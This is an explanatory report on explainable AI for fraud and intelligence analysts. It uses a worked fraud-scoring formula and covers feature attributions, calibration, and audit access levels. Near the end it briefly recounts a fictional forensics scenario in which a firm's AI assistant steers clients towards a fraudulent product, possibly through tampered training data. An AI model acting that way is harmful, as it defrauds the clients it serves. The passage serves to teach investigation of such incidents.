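# From Black-Box to Grey-Box AI Tools: Explainable AI for Analysts

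## What are black-box, grey-box and white-box AI tools?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. It matters most to people who must act on those outputs and answer for the result, such as fraud analysts at a bank. For example, a model might flag a card payment and score it 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more suspicious, without giving a reason. The analyst then has to block the payment, phone the customer or let the payment through without knowing whether the score came from an unfamiliar device, a foreign address, the size of the payment or a quirk in the model's training data.

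Real fraud models are large, but one small enough to write out in full can stand in for them. It takes three yes/no inputs: a device new to the account (A), a foreign address (B) and a high amount (C). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model computes

score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.05C + 0.40AB

The last term equals 0.40 when the device is new and the address is foreign, and zero otherwise. The combination therefore adds far more than the two inputs add separately. Three yes/no inputs allow eight different payments:

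| New device (A) | Foreign address (B) | High amount (C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.10 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.35 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.80 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |

The bottom row is the analyst's alert. The analyst sees neither the formula nor the table, and can't work them out from experience on the job. If the bank sends analysts every payment that scores above 0.50, only the last two rows reach the queue, and they differ only in the amount. An analyst who tried to learn the model from these alerts would find that high amounts raise the score slightly, but would learn nothing about the effect of the device and the address, which account for nearly all of the score.

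### Black boxes and white boxes

A black box is a tool whose user sees the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. The usual cause is complexity. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) attribute the opacity of deep neural networks to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, which nobody can follow by eye. A tool can also be a black box because its workings are secret. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) cite COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, whose workings its vendor kept as a trade secret. The example model is a black box for the same reason, since anyone could follow its formula but the analyst does not have it. The same tool can thus be a white box to the data scientist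 who built it and a black box to the analyst who uses it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make a similar point by including the audience in their definition of explainable AI.

Black-box tools pose a practical problem when they disagree. Guidotti and colleagues describe a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points across the three large US credit bureaus. A lender who has one of those scores, but no explanation of how the bureau calculated it, cannot judge which bureau is more accurate.

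A white box is a model whose entire workings a competent user can read and follow. Guidotti and colleagues list the usual candidates: decision trees (branching sequences of simple tests), if-then rules, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Models in these families can still be hard to understand, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency. An algorithmically transparent model can be analysed mathematically, so a user can understand how it gets from input to output. In a decomposable model, every input, parameter and calculation also makes sense on its own. A simulatable model is, in addition, simple enough for a person to think through as a whole, which rules out a rule list with too many rules. Wanner's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Makers* (2021), describes an industrial maintenance project that converted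 an opaque model into readable rules with no loss of performance. In the more complicated parts of the plant, the rules grew long and hard to follow, so the maintenance staff could read them but may not have understood them.

### What "grey box" means

Between the two lies the grey box, and here the vocabulary gets muddled, because engineers and XAI researchers use the term for different things.

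To an engineer, a grey-box model combines theory with data. Someone modelling how a machine heats up might take the equations from physics and fit their constants to temperature readings. "Grey" here describes where the knowledge came from, and a user may or may not be able to read the result. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025), in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, say the term has no clear definition and propose splitting it in two. "Human-grey" models are based on theory but have become too complex to follow easily, such as finite element models, which simulate an object by dividing it into many small pieces. "Data-grey" models come from data but stay readable. The paper's example is the decision tree, which XAI researchers treat as the standard white box.

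In explainable AI, "grey-box" has two meanings specific to the field. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2020), in *White, Grey, Black*, use it for a black-box system with explanations added. Others use it for a model that combines readable and opaque parts. For example, Sengupta, Grau and colleagues (2016), in *Grey-Box Model*, use the results of an accurate opaque model to guide a readable one that would otherwise need more data. *Greybox XAI* (2022) combines a deep network, which turns an image into terms from a symbolic knowledge base, with a transparent model that works from those terms.

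In this report, a grey box is a tool that shows its user part of what drives its outputs, through added explanations or a partly readable design. This definition covers both XAI uses of the term. The report does not use the engineering sense from here on.

Wanner, Herm and colleagues noticed that XAI researchers assume grey boxes raise users' confidence, although few people had designed tests of this assumption. They proposed a study comparing black-box, grey-box and white-box support in low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. Their paper is research in progress, with hypotheses and a study design but no results, so it is not evidence that explanations work.

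A year later, *Do you really want to know why?* (Wanner, 2021) reported results for a low-stakes task. In the experiment, 262 people with industrial backgrounds played quality inspectors and sorted images of steel plates into six types of surface defect. Each person judged 14 images unaided, then judged them again with one of three tools. The black box was a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees. The grey box was the same forest with explanations from SHAP and LIME, two widely used post-hoc methods, and the white box was a single decision tree. People were more confident and more often right in the second round, but the type of tool made no significant difference to either measure.

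That result calls for some caution. Everyone saw the images twice, so familiarity may account for part of the improvement, although it cannot explain the lack of a difference between the groups. The tools were right on only 10 of the 14 images, roughly the level of the unaided participants, and nobody learned during the study whether a recommendation was correct. The task was also easy to understand and had no serious consequences. Wanner suggests that participants may not have needed an explanation, but an analyst dealing with a disputed payment and an angry customer might.

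### Kinds of explanation

A model with built-in interpretability can be read directly. For example, the path through a decision tree shows exactly how the tree reached its answer. Post-hoc methods are separate procedures, applied after training, that try to explain a model nobody can read. As a rule of thumb, *An interpretable semi-supervised classifier using two different strategies for amended self-labeling* (2020) recommends a readable model when people need to inspect the whole model and the problem does not need a very powerful technique, and post-hoc methods when an organisation already has a black box. The paper adds that post-hoc methods often explain single outputs or rank inputs without giving a view of the model as a whole. It uses "grey box" only for one remedy, a readable surrogate that imitates the trained black box.

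Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the alert scored 0.85, a local explanation might be that the foreign address matters a great deal, since the same payment with a domestic address would have scored 0.35. This is correct but a poor guide to other cases, because a foreign address adds only 0.10 when the payment comes from a familiar device. A global explanation would be that scores never exceed 0.35 unless a new device and a foreign address occur together. Analysts clearing a queue mostly need local explanations, while people who approve the tool for use or investigate why it keeps flagging the same group of customers need global ones.

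Explanation methods also differ in the access they need. Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they only feed it inputs and record the outputs. Others use the internals of one type of model, such as the branches of a forest or the gradients of a neural network, so a customer cannot use them if the vendor will not open the code. Even model-agnostic methods need permission to run queries. Guidotti and colleagues asked whether an explainer may query a black box at will or must rely on a fixed set of past decisions, but left the question aside because they found too little work on it. With unlimited queries, eight would cover every possible case in the example model. A tool with thirty yes/no inputs has more than a billion possible cases, so a method has to sample some of them and estimate the rest.

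### Two trade-offs

People often say that explainability costs accuracy. The phrase runs together two trade-offs that arise at different moments and call for different remedies.

One trade-off in choosing a model is between readability and accuracy. Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024) state the common view that simpler algorithms tend to perform worse, so a random forest will probably beat a single decision tree but be harder to understand. Wanner's steel-plate models fit this pattern, with accuracy across the image set of about 90% for the forest and 85% for the tree. The maintenance project does not, because conversion to rules did not reduce accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that the trade-off exists but point out that people who understand a system can find and correct its faults, so readability can also improve performance. The trade-off may also be less gradual than the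 usual diagrams show. Herm (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities*, compared readable and opaque algorithms on performance and on how explainable users found them, and the algorithms fell into three groups of explainability instead of a steady gradient. The trade-off is best treated as a tendency that an organisation has to measure on its own data.

The other trade-off is between an explanation's simplicity and its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model does. Guidotti and colleagues calculate fidelity the same way as accuracy, but compare against the black box's output instead of the true answer. Suppose again that the bank reviews every payment scored above 0.50, and someone gives the analyst the one-condition summary "the tool flags new devices." This agrees with the tool on six of the eight possible payments and fails on the two where the device is new but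 the address is domestic. "The tool flags new devices with foreign addresses" agrees on all eight, but needs a second condition. It still doesn't explain why one alert scores 0.80 and another 0.85. Only the formula accounts for every score exactly, and the formula for a real fraud model would be far too long to be useful.

Adding a post-hoc explanation to a tool already in use does not change its scores or their accuracy, but the explanation may misdescribe the model. Replacing the tool with a white box removes that risk but may change how often the scores are right. The explanation's faithfulness affects the accuracy of the scores only when an organisation retires the black box and lets a surrogate make the decisions. Each mismatch between the two models then changes a decision, for better or worse.

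An explanation can have high fidelity even when the model is wrong. A customer who has just moved abroad and bought a new phone will score at least 0.80 on the example model. An exact explanation would attribute the score to the device and the address, but the payment would still be legitimate.

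## What do analysts need to know about a tool's output?

Even an exact explanation of the score would be little help with the customer who has just moved abroad and bought a new phone. It would show every step from the payment to the score, but not whether the training data included such customers or how often payments that score 0.80 or more turn out to be fraud. The analyst's decision depends on both facts.

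Researchers have studied what analysts need through interviews, a simulated crisis and demonstrations of a prototype, mostly in defence intelligence and cyber security. The studies are small, and none measured whether analysts made better decisions once they had the information they wanted. They are more useful as descriptions of the work an explanation has to fit into.

### How intelligence analysts reach a judgement

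Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven experienced analysts from the UK Ministry of Defence for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), but left one out because that analyst's role was too different. The other six covered subjects such as cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, an interview method that brings out the thinking behind skilled work. Each analyst described a typical day and then one memorable task from start to finish. One researcher sorted the statements into themes, and the analysts checked diagrams of their own accounts.

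The tasks followed a common path, though analysts often returned to earlier steps. An analyst noticed that something needed attention, formed a hunch about what was going on, investigated to test it, and delivered a claim to the official or commander who wanted it. Four of the six analysts described ways of judging how credible their information was and how likely a hypothesis was to be true. Four relied on colleagues to challenge their findings, and four kept records linking their judgements and caveats to the source reports.

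The interviewer asked about past tasks, not about an AI tool, so the researchers inferred what analysts need from one. They argue that an analyst who receives only a result cannot tell which lines of inquiry the system has covered, which ones deserve more work, or what kind of argument supports the answer. Analysts also expect gaps in data and sometimes go out to fill them, but the researchers worry that a system may treat the data it holds as complete. The fraud model could easily do this. If the bank has no record of the device and its software enters a zero, a low-value payment with a foreign address scores 0.20. It would have scored 0.80 with a new device on record. An explanation of the 0.20 would correctly show that the device added nothing, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect a blank field.

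A tool can also weaken the expertise people need to check it. Hepenstal and colleagues give the example of software that extracts names and places from reports into a database, so that analysts no longer read the reports. This saves time, but the analysts gradually lose their sense of what is normal, and so their ability to notice what is odd or missing. A fraud analyst who sees only payments scored above 0.50 faces a similar risk.

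The study draws on a framework for transparency from *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents* (Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The framework requires both an explanation of the output and enough openness about the system's processes for the user to check its goals and constraints. Suppose an investigator asks a chatbot whether a suspect owns a car, and it answers no. The explanation might be that no vehicle record matched the name. But the chatbot might have searched only one region's records, a constraint that matters more and that the explanation leaves out. In *What are you thinking?* (2020), Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues built the approach into Pan, a prototype chatbot for criminal investigations.

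### Defending the judgement to other people

Analysts are accountable for their decisions, and other people can usually ask them to explain. A customer may ask why the bank blocked a payment, or a minister may ask why an agency expects an attack. If the analyst can only say that the model gave a score of 0.85, the person asking has no reasoning to examine or dispute.

Intelligence services have turned this duty into written standards. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements. In Britain, the Butler Review of 2004 found that key assessments before the invasion of Iraq had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating a professional head of intelligence assessment, whose standards require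 analysis to be auditable and objective, among other things. Black-box tools make such standards harder to meet. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* that a single output may blend sources of very different reliability, and the analyst may be unable to separate them.

People in different positions also need different explanations. This was a central point of *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, which Knack, Carter and Babuta wrote in December 2022 for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers consulted stakeholders and found that technical work on explainability concentrated on the mathematics. They recommended separate explanations for data scientists, analysts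 and oversight bodies, and wanted analysts to help test models and screens because how people handle an output depends heavily on where they work.

Hughes and colleagues followed this up for the same institute with interviews and focus groups involving 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning classifier. The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results from a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could read. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. Technical knowledge varied so much that the better-informed officials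 led the discussion, and one of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

The participants generally agreed that a finished assessment needs to include little more about AI than the fact that it played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing the tool's limits. Hughes and colleagues propose giving analysts technical measures such as precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the tool flags), along with the origin of the training data. The analyst would reduce these to two ratings, for the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would inform the analyst's use of the standard phrases for probability and confidence in British assessments.

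The proposed single rating suits a busy minister, but it describes the model's general record, which may not hold for a particular case. A fraud model could be right about 95% of its alerts but wrong about nearly all of the few that involve recent emigrants. An analyst would need to know about that weakness before relying on the overall figure.

### When the information itself is doubtful

In threat intelligence, which concerns who might attack and how, much of the uncertainty comes from the information fed into the model rather than from the model itself. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), a conceptual chapter that draws on existing research, describes a basic case in which two analysts pass their findings to a third. The third analyst cannot see the original sources, so cannot judge how reliable they are, and secrecy rules often prevent asking.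 If both colleagues relied on the same informant, the third analyst, or a tool that combines their findings, may count one rumour as two independent reports.

NATO countries give a piece of information two grades, one for the reliability of its source and one for the credibility of its content. Van Gerwen and colleagues find these grades useful but too coarse, since a source can be dependable in one situation and not in another. People also interpret verbal labels such as "likely" differently, even when the labels are defined. Numbers work better in some of the research they review, but in one study less experienced analysts became overconfident with numbers.

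The chapter also warns against judging a tool by its accuracy alone. A system that predicted crime in Washington, DC was highly accurate, but its danger zone covered the whole downtown pedestrian area, so police could do little with it. Officers searching for roadside bombs in Iraq got more practical use from systems that were around 30% accurate and accounted for uncertainty. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but they show that an accuracy figure means little until someone specifies what the prediction is meant to help people do.

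Deliberate deception is harder still to deal with. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers generated fake threat reports and experts judged them to be as true as genuine ones. A tool that took in such a report could faithfully explain its output by highlighting the decisive phrases, but those phrases would still be false. The analyst therefore also needs to know where the report came from and who or what has altered it since. Oversight bodies need the same history when they ask, perhaps years later, whether an agency had good enough grounds for an intrusive investigation.

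### SHAP and LIME on source code

Analysts at work rarely get that kind of history from an explanation tool. They are more likely to get a feature attribution, a list of inputs with a number for how far each pushed the output up or down. In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) describe what happened when their team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, added attributions to a tool meant for cyber security analysts.

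The tool was a neural network that read files of Python code and judged whether each one contained machine learning, to point analysts to parts of a software system that might need extra testing. Suh and colleagues, who had not built the model, tested whether widely used explanation methods could make it clearer. They chose SHAP and LIME, the two methods from Wanner's steel-plate experiment. Users of their web application first saw a table of confidence scores for each file. They could then open a file to see highlights on the words that counted for or against the model's answer.

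The published sample of scores shows why analysts might want more than a percentage. A file called "uses_np_no_ml.py" scored 87.4% for machine learning, but its name suggests that it uses numpy, a common library for numerical work, and contains no machine learning. If so, the model's high score was wrong. Another file, "concealed_linr.py", seems from its name to contain a concealed linear regression, but the model gave it 14.1% for linear regression and 41.7% for a neural network.

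The highlights did help people question the model. They showed that it treated numpy as a sign of machine learning, which would explain the first mistake. One user asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python code. Users said any explanation was better than none and that having one made them more confident about using AI. Suh and colleagues also found that the highlights gave analysts and developers something concrete to discuss.

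The biggest problem was that the two methods contradicted each other. The researchers had hoped that using both would make the explanations more robust, but SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the model's answer while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. This confused users, and the researchers suspect that it also makes people distrust the model, although an output can be correct even when its explanations disagree. Van Gerwen and colleagues mention similar disagreements between explanation methods in cyber threat intelligence.

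Users also had trouble distinguishing the model from its explanations. After the researchers explained the difference, the analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes, which neither method does. Going through the highlighted words file by file was slow, and the displays required more experience with charts than these users had. They wanted higher-level explanations that would not interrupt their work. Such an explanation might be a sentence saying that the file appears to train a decision tree in its second function, instead of forty coloured words. They also wanted to understand the model in their own setting, on files it had not seen before.

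This was an early case study without a formal evaluation. Suh and colleagues formed their impressions while demonstrating successive versions to stakeholders and people representative of the intended analysts, and they do not say how many took part. They did not compare the tool with a version that showed only the score, so it is unclear whether the highlights improved users' judgement of the code. Users' extra confidence is not evidence of improvement, particularly when some explanations conflicted. The case does give good reason to doubt the common claim that SHAP and LIME are ready for non-technical users.

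### Triage and assessment

The people who saw the Lincoln Laboratory tool wanted something quick to read, while the officials in the election exercise wanted more detail and corroboration. Much of the difference comes from how much time the work allows. Someone sorting a queue of alerts has perhaps a few minutes for each one, so an explanation that takes five minutes to interpret may take more time than it saves. An intelligence assessment usually allows more time, though Hughes and colleagues warn that checking an AI's output by hand can use up the hours the AI was supposed to free.

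Feedback differs even more. A fraud analyst can phone the customer and often learn the truth the same day. The record is incomplete, because a fraud that the analyst let through may surface weeks later as a complaint to another department, but over thousands of payments a bank can work out how often a score of 0.85 meant fraud. Intelligence analysts seldom get comparable feedback. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Puzzles, such as where an enemy will attack, have an answer that someone can check, while mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years, depend on human behaviour and may have no definite answer yet. Even after the event, analysts rarely know what would have happened if their side had acted differently. If a warning leads to stronger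 defences and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or may have prevented one.

Dstl's staff had the same difficulty when they tried to measure whether AI was helping analysts. They found controlled experiments less useful than they had hoped, partly because there was often too little data for a statistically meaningful result. An assessment team may therefore lack the adequate track record that a bank can ask for before it trusts a tool, and may have to rely on sources and reasoning instead.

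Mistakes also do different kinds of harm in the two types of work. A single wrong assessment can help to start a war, whereas a wrong decision about a payment loses some money or annoys a customer. The greater danger with payments is a systematic fault that repeats the error across the whole queue. The officials in the exercise would accordingly let an AI finding trigger an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on that finding alone. Plenty of work falls between the two types. A cyber analyst may open an alert as routine triage and an hour later be assessing which state is behind an intrusion, and the explanation that was adequate for the first task will not be detailed enough for the second.

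### The questions analysts ask

Suh and colleagues end with questions they think explanation methods should address, including when the model will fail, what its training data lacked and how uncertain its output is. Some of the officials in the election exercise asked how the system had performed in the past and how its makers had trained it. The people Dstl spoke to wanted to know how they could tell whether an AI was any good. The table combines these questions with others that arise from the studies above and compares them with what a feature attribution offers.

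| Question | Does a feature attribution answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which inputs drove this output? | Yes, if it is faithful to the model |
| Why should those inputs matter? | No |
| How sure is the tool, and how often is it right when it is this sure? | No |
| When does the model fail? | Only by hinting, as when it highlights an irrelevant word |
| What was missing from the training data, or from this case? | No |
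| How reliable are the sources behind the inputs? | No |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No |

The second question is easy to overlook because a list of inputs looks like a list of reasons. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, a framework from a UK centre for security research, separates three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a group of features that tend to occur together, a "belief" is a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action. In the fraud example, the cluster is a new device with a foreign address. The belief might be that a thief abroad is using stolen card details on their own phone, and the policy might be to hold the payment and call the customer. An attribution supplies the features and sometimes the cluster. An analyst who also knows the belief can see that the same two features have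 an innocent explanation if the customer has moved house, and knows what to ask the customer.

Analysts need records of past cases to judge how certain a result is, because neither the score nor its attributions can establish this alone. The device and the address would receive the same attributions whether 85 in every 100 such payments had proved fraudulent or only 20, since attributions describe only how the model calculates its score. Information about failures and missing data has to come from tests and from the people who built the model. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of the machine-learning models tested got worse over time as conditions diverged from their training data, so information gathered when a tool is bought will soon be out of date.

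The organisation has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because no explanation method can determine that. The bank in the example decided this when it chose to review only payments scoring above 0.50, whether or not anyone told the analysts why.

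## What can a tool show at each level between black box and white box?

A bank can show its analysts several kinds of information besides a score. The table lists them for the payment that scored 0.85, ordered by how much of the model they reveal. The track record and past cases are invented, but the other entries follow from the example model's formula.

| Level | What the analyst would see | Question it answers |
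|---|---|---|
| Case data alone | New device, foreign address, high amount | What happened in this payment? |
| Label or score | "Review", or 0.85 | How suspicious is the payment, according to the model? |
| Calibrated confidence and known limits | "About 65 in 100 past alerts with this score were fraud. Less reliable for customers who have just moved abroad." | How often is the tool right at this score, and where does it fail? |
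| Feature attributions | New device +0.40, foreign address +0.30, high amount +0.05, added to a starting score of 0.10 | Which inputs drove this score? |
| Counterfactuals and similar past cases | "With a domestic address the score would be 0.35." Four similar payments: three frauds and one customer who had moved | What would have changed the result, and how did similar cases turn out? |
| Rules or a surrogate for the whole model | "The tool flags new devices with foreign addresses." | How does the tool behave in general? |
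| Internal representations | The combined device-and-address term is active and adds 0.40 | What happens between input and output? |
| Full model | score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.05C + 0.40AB | How does the model calculate every score? |

Each level also leaves something out and invites its own mistake.

| Level | What stays hidden | A likely misreading | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case data alone | Everything about the model | Assuming the model used exactly the fields on the screen | Knowledge of fraud |
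| Label or score | The reasons, and how often the score is right | Taking 0.85 for an 85% chance of fraud | Knowing what the scale and the threshold mean |
| Calibrated confidence and known limits | The reasons | Applying an average to an unusual customer | Ease with frequencies |
| Feature attributions | How inputs combine, and whether the score is right | Taking whatever raised the score for proof of fraud | Understanding each input and the starting score |
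| Counterfactuals and similar past cases | Other changes that would also have worked, and less similar cases | Taking a change in the score for a change in the facts | Judging which changes and comparisons are realistic |
| Rules or a surrogate | Cases where the surrogate and the model disagree | Taking the surrogate for the model | Following rules and reading a fidelity figure |
| Internal representations | What the intermediate values mean in ordinary terms | Giving a value a neat name that only partly fits | Training in machine learning |
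| Full model | What the training data lacked, and whether the model is right | Taking a readable model for a correct one | Little for a short formula, a great deal for a neural network |

### From the case data to the full model

The case data show nothing about the model, but seeing them before the score can change how the analyst judges the case. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe designs in which people make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, so that they think the case through. An analyst who sees a score of 0.85 first may only look for reasons to agree with it.

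Attributions are easy to misread. Like any local explanation, the +0.40 for the new device applies only to this alert. The list also doesn't show that the device and the address add an extra 0.40 only when they occur together. It splits that amount between them, so each looks suspicious on its own.

Counterfactuals are easier to grasp, but an alert often has more than one. A domestic address would have lowered the alert's score to 0.35, and a familiar device would have lowered it to 0.25. An analyst who sees only one of these may conclude that the other input hardly matters. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), similar past cases can mislead when the training data cover some kinds of case much better than others. If the bank's records contain very few recent emigrants, the closest matches to an honest emigrant's payment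 may all be frauds.

A surrogate gives a wider view but loses some accuracy about the model. In *Task 3*, its guidance on building explainable systems, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) warns that such approximations may not capture the full complexity of an opaque model, so relying on them too heavily can mislead.

The model's internal representations are the next level below the rules. *Grey-Box Techniques*, a web page on ways to open up algorithms, distinguishes parameters, which normally stay fixed after training, from activations, the intermediate values that change with each input. In the example model, the 0.40 is a parameter and the product AB is an activation. In a large neural network, neither comes with a label. One technique on the page leaves the lower part of the network opaque and replaces the upper part with a readable model. The result is like a doctor's explanation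 that a patch of skin is worrying because it is dark and irregular. The patient can follow that reasoning but may need to see several pictures to learn what "irregular" means.

Even disclosing the full model may not adequately explain a decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual.

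### What calibration means

A score of 0.80 may not mean an 80% chance of fraud. The bank can check by counting how many past alerts with that score turned out to be fraud. Suppose 60 out of 100 did. If the score were well calibrated, about 80 would have, so it overstates the chance of fraud by 20 percentage points. An analyst who reads the score as a probability would expect 20 honest customers among the 100, when there are 40. With a sample this small, the long-run fraud rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, but that is still well below 80%.

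Calibration is different from the ability to tell fraud from legitimate payments. A tool that gave every payment the same score, equal to the overall fraud rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which payments to review. A badly calibrated tool can still put the most suspicious payments at the top of the queue.

A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, calculates it by sorting cases into ten bands by score and finding the gap, in each band, between the average score and the actual rate. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Suppose a tool scores 9,900 ordinary payments at 0.01, of which 99 are fraud, as well as the 100 alerts at 0.80. Its expected calibration error is

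(9,900/10,000) × |0.01 − 0.01| + (100/10,000) × |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.002

A vendor could truthfully advertise an error of 0.002, but the analysts see only the alerts, where the error is a hundred times as large. A bank should therefore ask for calibration figures for the scores that reach its queue.

Fraud tools are particularly prone to this problem because fraud is rare, so developers often rebalance the training data to include enough examples of it. Suppose that 1% of payments are fraudulent and a developer discards honest ones until half of the training set is fraud. In that set, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that a payment is fraudulent. But real payments include 99 honest ones for every fraud, so the same score means odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

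Liu tested several kinds of rebalancing on five public datasets, none of them about payment fraud, using two types of model built from many decision trees. Throwing away common cases raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186. The damage was greatest on a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, but a control experiment suggested this was mostly because only about 50 training examples remained. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, raised the average error only to 0.061.

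The usual repair is recalibration. The developer takes cases that the model did not train on, compares its scores with what happened, and fits a curve that converts each score into the rate observed. In the worked case, 0.80 would become 0.60. In Liu's results, recalibrating the SMOTE models cut the average error to 0.021, lower than before any rebalancing. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, cites simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the damage. None of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a calibration measure, so a developer who follows common research practice may never notice the problem. A bank that recalibrates must also reconsider its threshold. If an old score of 0.50 becomes 0.30, keeping the threshold at 0.50 will remove many alerts from the queue without warning.

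A good calibration can also go out of date. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) trained a model on older cryptocurrency transactions and tested it on later ones. Illicit transactions made up about 12% of the labelled training data but less than 5% of the final test period. Average precision, which measures how well a model concentrates the illicit cases near the top of its ranking, fell from 0.925 in an intermediate period to 0.537 in the last one. They warn that investigators may read the model's scores as probabilities, even though models of this type are often miscalibrated.

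A tool that shows calibrated confidence should also show its known limits, since an overall rate can hide a weakness like the one with recent emigrants. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) asked nine people what they would want to know about a healthcare tool that predicted adverse events. Four asked about its performance, but none mentioned a standard metric. They wanted to know, for instance, which patients it might work worse for. A fraud analyst could use this kind of answer too, such as "only 2 of the last 40 alerts about recent emigrants were fraud."

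How a tool presents a confidence score also affects how people read it. Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* that people can read too much into small differences between percentages. Traffic-light symbols avoid this and are quicker to read, but they would show 0.80 and 0.85 in the same colour. A count such as "60 of the last 100" at least makes clear what the percentage is a percentage of.

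### Why the levels are not a ladder

The levels help analysts answer different questions, so a more open level is not always better. Opening the model further does not help with a question about something outside it. Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI, which they and their collaborators compiled from interviews with 20 designers. Six of its nine categories concern how the model reaches its outputs. The other three cover the model's performance, its training data and what people can do with its output.

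The fraud rate among alerts with a given score can decide a case. No part of the model contains this rate, so even perfectly faithful attributions would not reveal it. Suppose blocking an honest payment costs the bank £200 in lost business, while letting a fraud through costs £100. Blocking is then cheaper only if the chance of fraud is more than two in three. An analyst who reads a score of 0.80 as an 80% chance of fraud blocks the payment, but one who knows that only 60 in 100 alerts with that score were fraud lets it through or phones the customer first.

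Early experiments weakly support this. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people judge which predictions to rely on and attributions did not. However, neither made decisions more accurate, and only nine people saw the attributions. Attributions can also do harm if they make people more confident without making them more accurate, as explanations did in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

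The bank can also check calibration using only old scores and their outcomes, even if the vendor reveals nothing about the model. The check is easier for alerts than for payments below the threshold, because nobody investigates most of the payments the tool lets through.

Attributions can still do something that a count cannot, which is to suggest questions for the customer.

### What analysts, developers and auditors can reach

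How much of a tool a person can inspect often depends more on contracts than on mathematics. A developer who built the model can see its parameters, training data and test results, and needs all of them to find and fix a fault. An analyst usually sees only what the screen shows, and has little use for the parameters.

The bank's own technical staff may have less access than their job titles suggest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies access by what an investigator can obtain after something goes wrong. In this scheme, a company that uses another firm's model typically has grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs and settings but not the model's parameters or training data. "Grey" here describes the evidence available to an investigator, which may be much more than the tool shows an analyst.

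In a fictional example of the scheme, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and the firm, the model's provider and an outside regulator all investigate. The firm can search its logs and the documents the assistant consulted, but cannot look inside the model. The provider can test whether someone tampered with the training data. The regulator sees only what the assistant did unless the other two cooperate, so it has to report its conclusions with less confidence.

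Auditors' access depends on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists internal teams as usually having full access, trusted outside auditors as having partial access, and regulators as having full or partial access. Independent researchers and ordinary users can generally only try inputs and observe outputs. This can show that a tool treats two similar customers differently, but often can't show why.

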